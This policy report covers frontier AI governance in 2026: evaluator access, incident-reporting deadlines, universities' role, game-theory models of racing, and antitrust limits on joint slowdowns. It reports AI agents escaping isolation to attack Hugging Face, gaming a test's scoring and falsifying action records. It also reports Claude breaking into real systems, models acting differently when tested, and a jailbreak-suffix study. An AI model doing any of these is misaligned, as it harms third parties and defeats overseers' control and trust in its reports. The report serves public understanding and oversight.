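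XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. After the Mythos 5 incident, they disagreed over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. The difference matters greatly to a regulator, because only better training would also protect people outside the test.

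A model can also become more reckless when it believes it is in a test. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorized access to real systems.

Evaluators can partly avoid these problems by examining records of what models did during training and ordinary internal work. METR and Apollo plan to do this at OpenAI, and it requires much more access than a conventional test. The records can also be misleading if the model suspected someone was watching or the company's monitors missed the behaviour.

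### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident at OpenAI shows how information travelled when something went badly wrong. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such behaviour. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both barriers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board of their own and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

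| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the test began |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI starts the test, and agents begin to communicate that evening | 0 |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack | 3 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | 8 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 13 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 49 |
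| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's embedded team | 99 |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces its four embedded assessors | 131 |

OpenAI (2026) says its security team discovered unusual activity internally. Hugging Face had detected the intruders on its own servers and begun to contain them before the two companies' teams made contact. The first public warning came from Hugging Face, the victim. The software firm ElcomSoft recounts that Hugging Face still did not know at that point which model was behind the attack or who was running it. If the agents had attacked an organization with weaker security, the public might have learned about it later.

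The early accounts were also incomplete. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test. The outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the investigators' figure of 700 with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were involved. An official deciding how to respond on 22 July would have badly underestimated the incident.

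Three people carried out the outside investigation, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six unpaid days, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they described. The scope was a bigger limitation, because they focused on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. They did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before it came out.

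The investigation was still very fast by METR's standards, and it changed how people in the industry understood the incident. Amodei cited it as one of two reasons for his call to slow AI development. He feared that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

Officials moved more slowly. In November, about four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. In the United States, companies pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Neither step restricted the models or required OpenAI to change its testing. The embedded assessments at OpenAI were also voluntary, and the company announced them 131 days after the test began, slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double.

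### Whether a reporting deadline would have helped

California's 15-day deadline, which runs from the discovery of a critical incident, was already in force in July, but New York's 72-hour deadline was not.

OpenAI would have met the California deadline comfortably. Even if it knew everything by 13 July, the last day the investigators examined, its public disclosure came eight days later. That would have missed a New York-style 72-hour deadline, unless OpenAI only learned on 18 July or later that its own agents were responsible. Under the New York-style rule, officials might therefore have received an account a few days earlier, though a far less accurate one.

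It is less clear whether the incident counts as "critical" under California's SB 53. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control of a model, but only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal.

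The remaining clause that might apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. To count, the deception must make a catastrophe materially more likely and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents did break out of their isolated environment, and some falsified parts of the records of their actions. OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool an automated scoring program rather than its staff. A regulator could reply that the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, and that the agents defeated OpenAI's controls whatever their motive. Both readings are plausible, so a company could reasonably believe it had no duty to report one of the most alarming AI incidents so far. New York's amended law is close to California's, so the same doubt would probably arise there.

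Legislators could remove the doubt by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's systems, even if the damage is small. But if the deadline starts when an incident is discovered, undiscovered incidents will still go unreported. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while assembling more transcripts for METR, it realized that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

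The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and neither state's deadline would have started during that time. METR's request for the transcripts helped uncover it. The Decoder reports that in late July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, METR had already proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones in more depth. A legal duty to search regularly for incidents would go further, because a company that must report only what it finds has little reason to look hard.

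## What universities contribute and what holds them back

Academics influence AI governance by summarizing the evidence for governments, advising legislators, testing products already on the market, and training many of the people governments hire. But no university is among the organizations that Anthropic and OpenAI have let in as embedded evaluators.

### Summarizing the evidence for governments

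The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* so they could work from the same evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. About half of the 2026 edition's writers work at universities or academic institutes, and most of the others work at think tanks and nonprofits. The writers hold quite different views of AI, and include Sayash Kapoor, who sees it as a normal technology, and a researcher from Apollo.

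More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate experts to comment on the drafts. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also comment, but the writers have the final say. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so a government can use their findings without endorsing anyone's programme, but it has to decide for itself what to do.

The numbers in such a report go out of date quickly. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, could complete tasks that take a person 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. The report's more general findings have lasted better. Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, and five months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging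 Face while trying to cheat on a test.

If the evidence in a yearly report is two months old at publication and officials consult the report evenly over the following year, the evidence they read is eight months old on average. At the current rate, time horizons grow 3.7-fold in eight months. Just before the next edition, the evidence is 14 months old and horizons have grown about tenfold. Updating the report every four months would reduce the average age to four months, during which horizons slightly less than double.

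In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl said they published a first interim update in October 2025 because the field was moving so fast. A second followed in November. Short updates can correct the facts that go out of date fastest, while the yearly edition covers subjects that need longer review.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a newer United Nations body with a similar task, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Member states agreed to create it in September 2024, and the General Assembly passed the founding resolution on 26 August 2025. The 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General recommended a list.

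The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay and the United States voting against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US representative, who called the panel and a related series of meetings a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. US opposition is awkward for the panel because the country has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

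The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed, but ten months after the resolution and 21 months after the original agreement. Most of the delay came from setting up the panel, which the UN will not have to do again.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the AI panel with the UN's climate panel, which takes six to seven years over each assessment, and its counterpart for biodiversity, which takes three. Governments review the climate and biodiversity panels' drafts and approve the summaries. The AI panel doesn't need their approval, which saves a lot of time. But governments find it harder to dispute evidence after approving a summary of it, so the AI panel's findings may carry less political weight.

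The United Nations panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI capabilities. The panel also reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tigrinya. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes a November brief in which the panel pointed to tests developed with native speakers as a way for countries to check this themselves. The panel is not allowed to assess military uses of AI, because its founding resolution excludes them.

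Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He argues that governments could copy this omission into their rules. But the panel discusses companies' choices at length elsewhere in its report, so the risk seems greatest if legislators borrow only the definition.

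The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also publishes briefs between its yearly reports. It announced the first, about the attack on Hugging Face, on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief appeared 75 days after OpenAI's test began and 26 days after the outside investigators published their findings. This was too late to serve as a warning, but the panel did explain what the incident meant. It concluded that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel also doubted that today's safeguards would work against agents that can understand and plan around them.

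A government with no AI testers of its own could get this assessment for free, from people who had no instructions from OpenAI or any government. Two days later, Bengio published his speech to the UN Security Council, in which he raised the same concerns (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Faster publication means that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. The next yearly report is due in May 2027, when horizons will be about five times as long as in July 2026 if the trend holds.

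### Advice that became law in California

Newsom asked for expert advice on 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models had three leaders: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments, and finished the report on 17 June.

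The group did not endorse a particular bill. It argued that governments know too little about frontier AI to write detailed safety requirements, and should start by requiring companies to disclose more. Legislators adopted some of its recommendations almost unchanged and weakened others.

| What the group recommended | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety practices and test results | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments |
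| A government body should collect reports of serious incidents | Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | It protects employees who work on critical risks |
| Outsiders should evaluate models, with legal protection for researchers who do so in good faith | Developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved, but the law requires no outside evaluation and gives researchers no such protection |
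| Thresholds should not depend on training computation alone | The strictest duties also depend on annual revenue above $500 million |

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after asking for the advice, and 104 days after the final report. The law's duties took effect 94 days after that. Academic advice rarely becomes law this quickly. It helped that the governor had requested it himself and that SB 53 was already before the legislature. The recommendations that made it into the law were also the ones companies could most easily accept.

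The legislature left out the legal protection that the group wanted, often called a safe harbour, which would have helped university researchers most. A researcher who looks for flaws in a commercial model may have to break the company's terms of use, and can lose their account or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour would have reduced this risk.

The same people often summarize the evidence and advise legislators. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the writing of the California report and also wrote for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The overlap probably helped California act quickly, because the writers already knew the subject. It also means that several governments are relying on a small pool of experts, who may make the same mistakes.

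### Independent research and trained staff

The hospital study of the sepsis tool came from the University of Michigan, and the study of warm-sounding language models came from Oxford. Both groups studied existing products or models, so neither had to pay to build a frontier model.

Universities can also find flaws in models that they cannot inspect. In July 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and two other organizations wrote a program to search for strings of characters that would make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The search required access to a model's parameters, so they ran it on open-weight models. They then tried the strings on commercial chatbots, whose parameters were secret. The strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but rarely on Claude. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

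Governments also recruit from universities. Two Oxford academics, Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield, became research directors at the UK's AISI. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a university lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, which can be extended to four. The employee can stay on the university's payroll and return afterwards.

Loans like this matter because training new experts is slow. A doctorate takes about five years, long enough for the time horizon to double 14 times at the current rate. Funding more doctoral places now will not help an agency that needs testers next year, but it can help meet the agency's need for them in 2031.

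### Money, staff and access

Industry produced 91% of notable models in 2025, leaving very few to universities and governments. The main reason is the cost of training, which is growing far faster than any university's research budget. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost of training a state-of-the-art model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if this continues.

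Higher pay has drawn AI researchers into industry. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70% of new PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Those figures predate ChatGPT, and competition for staff has since become much more intense. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme about $250 million over four years. That is an extreme case, but AISI's advertised salaries for technical staff that year went up to only about £145,000.

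Researchers who move from universities to companies can still benefit society. Some work on safety, and some later bring what they have learned into government. But they can no longer publish whatever they find, and universities have fewer people left to teach the next group of students.

Researchers who stay at universities may still depend on AI companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, industry funds AI research heavily, and this draws the research toward commercial applications and away from effects on society. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly at large US technology firms, although governments had widely agreed that the panel should be independent of such firms. Many academics also use free computing or model access from the companies they study. A researcher whose next project depends on that support might choose a less sensitive question, even if the company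 makes no threat.

Access to unreleased models is a harder problem than money. A university researcher can usually study only what a company offers the public, and the prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face would never have been released. Universities may also struggle to do the work that METR does, because access is often brief, companies can redact the findings, academics have to teach, and students need publishable results.

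Open-weight models partly make up for this, because researchers can examine the inner workings of a nearly current system without a company's permission.

Academic publishing then adds its own delay. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, takes submissions in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December. Time horizons triple over those seven months. Medical journals can be slower. The Michigan sepsis study used data through October 2019 and came out in June 2021. AI researchers avoid most of the wait by posting their papers online before peer review. Officials can then read results almost at once, but have to judge their quality without reviewers' help.

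### Public computing compared with the frontier

Governments have tried to reduce universities' dependence on companies by paying for computers. The main US programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free use of computers, data and models. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. A much smaller pilot began a year later and relied partly on donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

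CSET estimated in 2024 that the pilot's computers could together perform at most 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, about as many as 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Large training runs typically achieve around 40% of the theoretical maximum. If the entire pilot trained a single model and did nothing else, the time it would need to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations is

10^26 / (0.4 × 3.77 × 10^18) ≈ 6.6 × 10^7 seconds

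or about 768 days. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used roughly five times as much computation for Grok 4, which came out in 2025. The pilot would need more than ten years for that.

The table compares several public programmes with the cluster of about 200,000 chips that xAI had in Memphis in 2025. The percentages are approximate because the chips differ somewhat in speed. Companies have since built larger clusters.

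| Programme | Chips | Share of xAI's 2025 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, United States | Equivalent to about 5,000 | 2.5% |
| Isambard-AI, University of Bristol, UK | 5,448 | 3% |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 | 12% |
| CalCompute, California | None yet; a plan is due by 1 January 2027 | 0% |
| One planned EU "AI gigafactory" | About 100,000 | 50% |

The three working systems together have about a sixth as many chips as xAI had at that one site, and those chips are shared among many projects, including climate models and drug research. CalCompute has not been built. SB 53 set up a group to design it, but the legislature must fund it separately. Building a public computer also takes time, even when the government is in a hurry. The UK announced Isambard-AI in September 2023 and opened the full machine 22 months later, in July 2025.

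These programmes will not let universities build rival frontier models, and governments should probably stop judging them by that standard. Testing an open-weight model, or retraining it to see whether its safeguards survive, takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to build it. A few thousand chips can support many such studies. Public computers cannot give researchers a closed model's parameters or a company's internal records, which they can get only if the company agrees or a law requires it.

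### How biologists held back in 1975

Scientists have slowed a promising technology themselves at least once. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result into bacteria. Some worried that this recombinant DNA could create dangerous microbes, for instance by giving common gut bacteria genes from viruses that cause tumours. In a letter published in July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest kinds of experiment.

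About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. The precautions included sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists continued to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

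The NIH guidelines took 23 months from Berg's letter, nearly twice as long as SB 53 took from its introduction until its first duties took effect. But the delay did little harm, because researchers had already stopped the experiments in question or were doing them under provisional precautions. The NIH revised the guidelines as evidence accumulated, and relaxed them considerably within three years because the feared microbes had not appeared.

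Several conditions made the pause possible. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them at universities or public institutes, and many of the leading scientists knew one another. They depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing money, without a new law. A scientist who waited a year might lose credit for a discovery but would not lose a business. The pause also covered only a narrow range of experiments, and everyone could see how it would end.

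Even so, competition soon strained the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved for the purpose. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work. The guidelines had come out just after the start of Genentech, the first company to build its business on recombinant DNA, but they did not bind private companies that took no federal money. Congress considered several bills to extend them to industry but passed none, and companies mostly complied voluntarily.

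Critics also disliked scientists writing the rules for their own work. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them.

AI research now resembles the biotechnology industry after Asilomar much more than the university laboratories before it. A letter from eleven leading professors could not stop a frontier training run, because professors don't carry them out. A government could follow the NIH's example and require safety precautions from everyone who uses NAIRR or a public grant, but that would mainly restrict academics, since frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, who expect new models.

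AI developers also lack an equivalent of the weakened bacteria, which let biologists continue most of their work because a microbe that escaped would be harmless. In July, OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents, but they escaped.

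## Why competing developers find it hard to slow down alone

Companies that train frontier models could slow down without a law, and many of their employees want them to, but competition makes it hard for any one company to do so alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

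A company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model of this problem.

### Two developers and one choice

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to be careful or to race. Being careful means testing a model and fixing its faults before building a stronger one. The table shows what each developer gains in a month, with A's gain first. The numbers are only illustrative.

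| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, are in a prisoner's dilemma where each can race or be careful. If B is careful, A gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by being careful. The same payoffs apply to B, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Warning A that a race is bad for everyone doesn't help, because A may already agree and still lose by being careful alone.

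### How soon someone must discover cheating

AI developers compete month after month, which gives them a reason to cooperate that they would not have if they competed only once. For example, developers A and B might agree to be careful until either discovers that the other is racing, after which both would race permanently.

Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a payoff of 1 next month. A company has a low β if it is impatient or doubts that the contest will last. If both stay careful, each gets

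3 + 3β + 3β² + … = 3/(1 − β)

A company that cheats gets 5 a month until its rival finds out, L months later, and 1 a month from then on. That is worth

[5(1 − β^L) + β^L]/(1 − β)

Being careful is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4β^L, or

β^L ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If a developer values each month's payoff at 90% of the previous month's (β = 0.9), staying careful is worth 30 in total. Cheating is worth about 28.7 if the rival discovers it after six months, but about 30.9 if discovery takes seven. The agreement therefore lasts only if developers can discover each other's cheating within six months.

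So faster detection can make restraint stable, even if the companies become no more altruistic and no court enforces the agreement. Outside evaluators might detect violations in time. METR published its report on four companies' internal AI agents 64 days after the assessment period ended. But Anthropic took about seven months to notice that Claude had broken into a real system in January, even though the evidence was in its own records.

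The six-month limit depends heavily on β and the payoffs. If β is 0.8 instead of 0.9, someone must discover cheating within three months. If β stays at 0.9 but a lone racer gets 9 instead of 5, the limit is two months. With both changes, it is one month. AI that speeds up AI research could cause both, since a short lead would be worth more and companies might expect the contest to end sooner. If a lead became permanent, the rival could no longer punish the cheat by returning to racing, so someone would have to discover the cheating before then.

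Detection also cannot start cooperation, because a company that expects its rival to race should still race. The companies need some way to begin being careful together. A false accusation would permanently end the modelled agreement, so a real agreement would need a milder response, such as a few months of racing. The model also leaves out everyone except the two developers, who could settle on a level of care that suits them but is too low for the public.

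### More rivals and more information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let developers choose how many precautions to take, rather than only whether to race. Their model is a single race to build the first very powerful AI, and it makes these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
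- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But it already wins with probability 1/n, and those wins become riskier by ε. The gain εse/µ equals the loss ε/n when

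s = µ/(en)

or s = 1 if that fraction is above 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the level of safety.

The table uses the model's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
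| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the danger in all these cases. More competitors usually increase it, but they can reduce it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

Knowing more about rivals can make a disaster more likely. If the leading team can see a rival just behind it, it has to cut precautions to stay ahead. In the model, its safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Two equally hostile teams that knew nothing about either team's capabilities would take every precaution at µ = 2, where µ measures how much skill matters. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for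 teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

This result differs from that of the payoff model, in which information about a rival makes restraint possible, because the two models involve different information. A company in the payoff model learns whether its rival is keeping an agreement, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how capable their rivals are and have no agreement to keep. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use agreements to escape a dangerous equilibrium, and note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

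An evaluator could therefore tell competitors whether a company is respecting a limit, but give details of its progress only to a government. Confirming that a model is below a capability limit would still reveal something about it. However, companies already learn a lot from one another's products and benchmark scores, so a short compliance report would probably add little to the danger. Publishing METR's findings at Anthropic in full might add more, which is a fair argument for some redactions.

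The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes one race with one winner, while actual developers release new AI systems every few months and open-weight developers soon catch up. The model fits best if the first company to automate AI research could gain a lead that nobody else could close.

### The argument that safety pays

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real"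 and that his strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field.

Developers also have reason to be careful because an accident can hurt all of them, for instance by provoking public anger or a ban. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

The payoff table shows when these arguments solve the problem. Suppose racing causes accidents with average losses of 3 a month. If the racer bears all the losses, racing alone leaves it with 2, less than the 3 it gets if both developers are careful. But if the two share the losses equally, the lone racer gets 3.5, so it still gains by racing while its rival is careful. An accident that hurts everyone gives developers a shared interest in safety, but each may still prefer that the others pay for it. Losing customers and staff is a stronger deterrent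 because the careless developer bears those losses itself.

There is some evidence for Amodei's view. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators within a day (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026), although most of the access it later granted was narrower. The attack on Hugging Face also led OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. Eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Altman told reporters in Washington that he supported legislation to slow AI development (Semafor, *Altman says he supports AI regulation*, 2026). OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public this year while it continues its safety work (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

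In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping future AI systems under control, resigned in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that pausing alone would mainly change which developer was ahead.

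Competition seems to spread safety practices most easily when they barely slow a company down. In SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), Emre Kazim similarly argues that outside verification can coexist with a market that rewards speed, but that collective restraint requires companies to act against their commercial incentives. OpenAI's pause shows that a company may stop on its own after a frightening incident, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would hold back while its rivals pulled ahead.

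Anthropic's conditional offer could also mean that its payoffs differ from those in the table. If it prefers joint restraint to racing alone, it only needs assurance that the others will slow down too. Its rivals can't tell from the offer whether Anthropic is sincere, so they too would need verification.

### What competition law allows

An agreement to slow down might also be illegal. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. These usually include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement.

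Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) covers the main kinds of joint safety work, and his later article compares several designs for a pause. The table summarizes the likely legal position in the United States, which could change depending on the details of an agreement.

| Joint activity | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Testing one another's models | Usually the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 with released models; unreleased ones are less certain |
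| Sharing safety methods and reports of incidents | Usually the rule of reason, but riskier if companies reveal commercial plans |
| Writing common safety standards | Usually the rule of reason, but riskier if the standards shut out competitors |
| Each company deciding for itself to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company hiring the same auditor, which can trigger a pause for all | Uncertain, since the separate contracts may work like a joint agreement |
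| A formal agreement to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se |

Companies already do some of the permitted work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum funds independent safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found few public details about how the sharing works.

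An agreement among developers to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient with an agreement on AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

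Felstead points out that an effective pause needs commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for cheating, but that these features also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. The payoff model relies on the same features. Each company could still slow down independently and watch what the others do, since parallel behaviour without an agreement is generally lawful. Without agreed limits and inspections, however, cheating would be much harder to recognize.

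On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's call to slow down, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, which they say could harm paying subscribers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and cites no internal documents. It alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

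The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a legal waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Public support for the same idea is not necessarily an agreement, and the companies may win. But a company that expects plaintiffs to quote its statements in a lawsuit has a reason to say less about safety.

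### Proposed exemptions

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss certain safety matters. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed an exemption for AI companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The exemption would resemble a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. Neither proposal clearly covers an agreement among developers to slow down.

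Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge joint research by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages they owe to the actual harm. The law does not cover agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow these agreements for a limited time, under public review, when they respond to a specific danger.

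The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, could act sooner. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into new ones. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, urged the agencies to cover AI standards and safety testing in any new guidelines. A company can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan, which the department gives in a "business review letter". Guidance and letters reassure companies about federal enforcement, but they don't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

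Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". That suspicion is reasonable, since established companies could use a joint speed limit to protect their lead from smaller rivals. An exemption would be safer if it covered only named risks, expired automatically and let a government agency attend the discussions.

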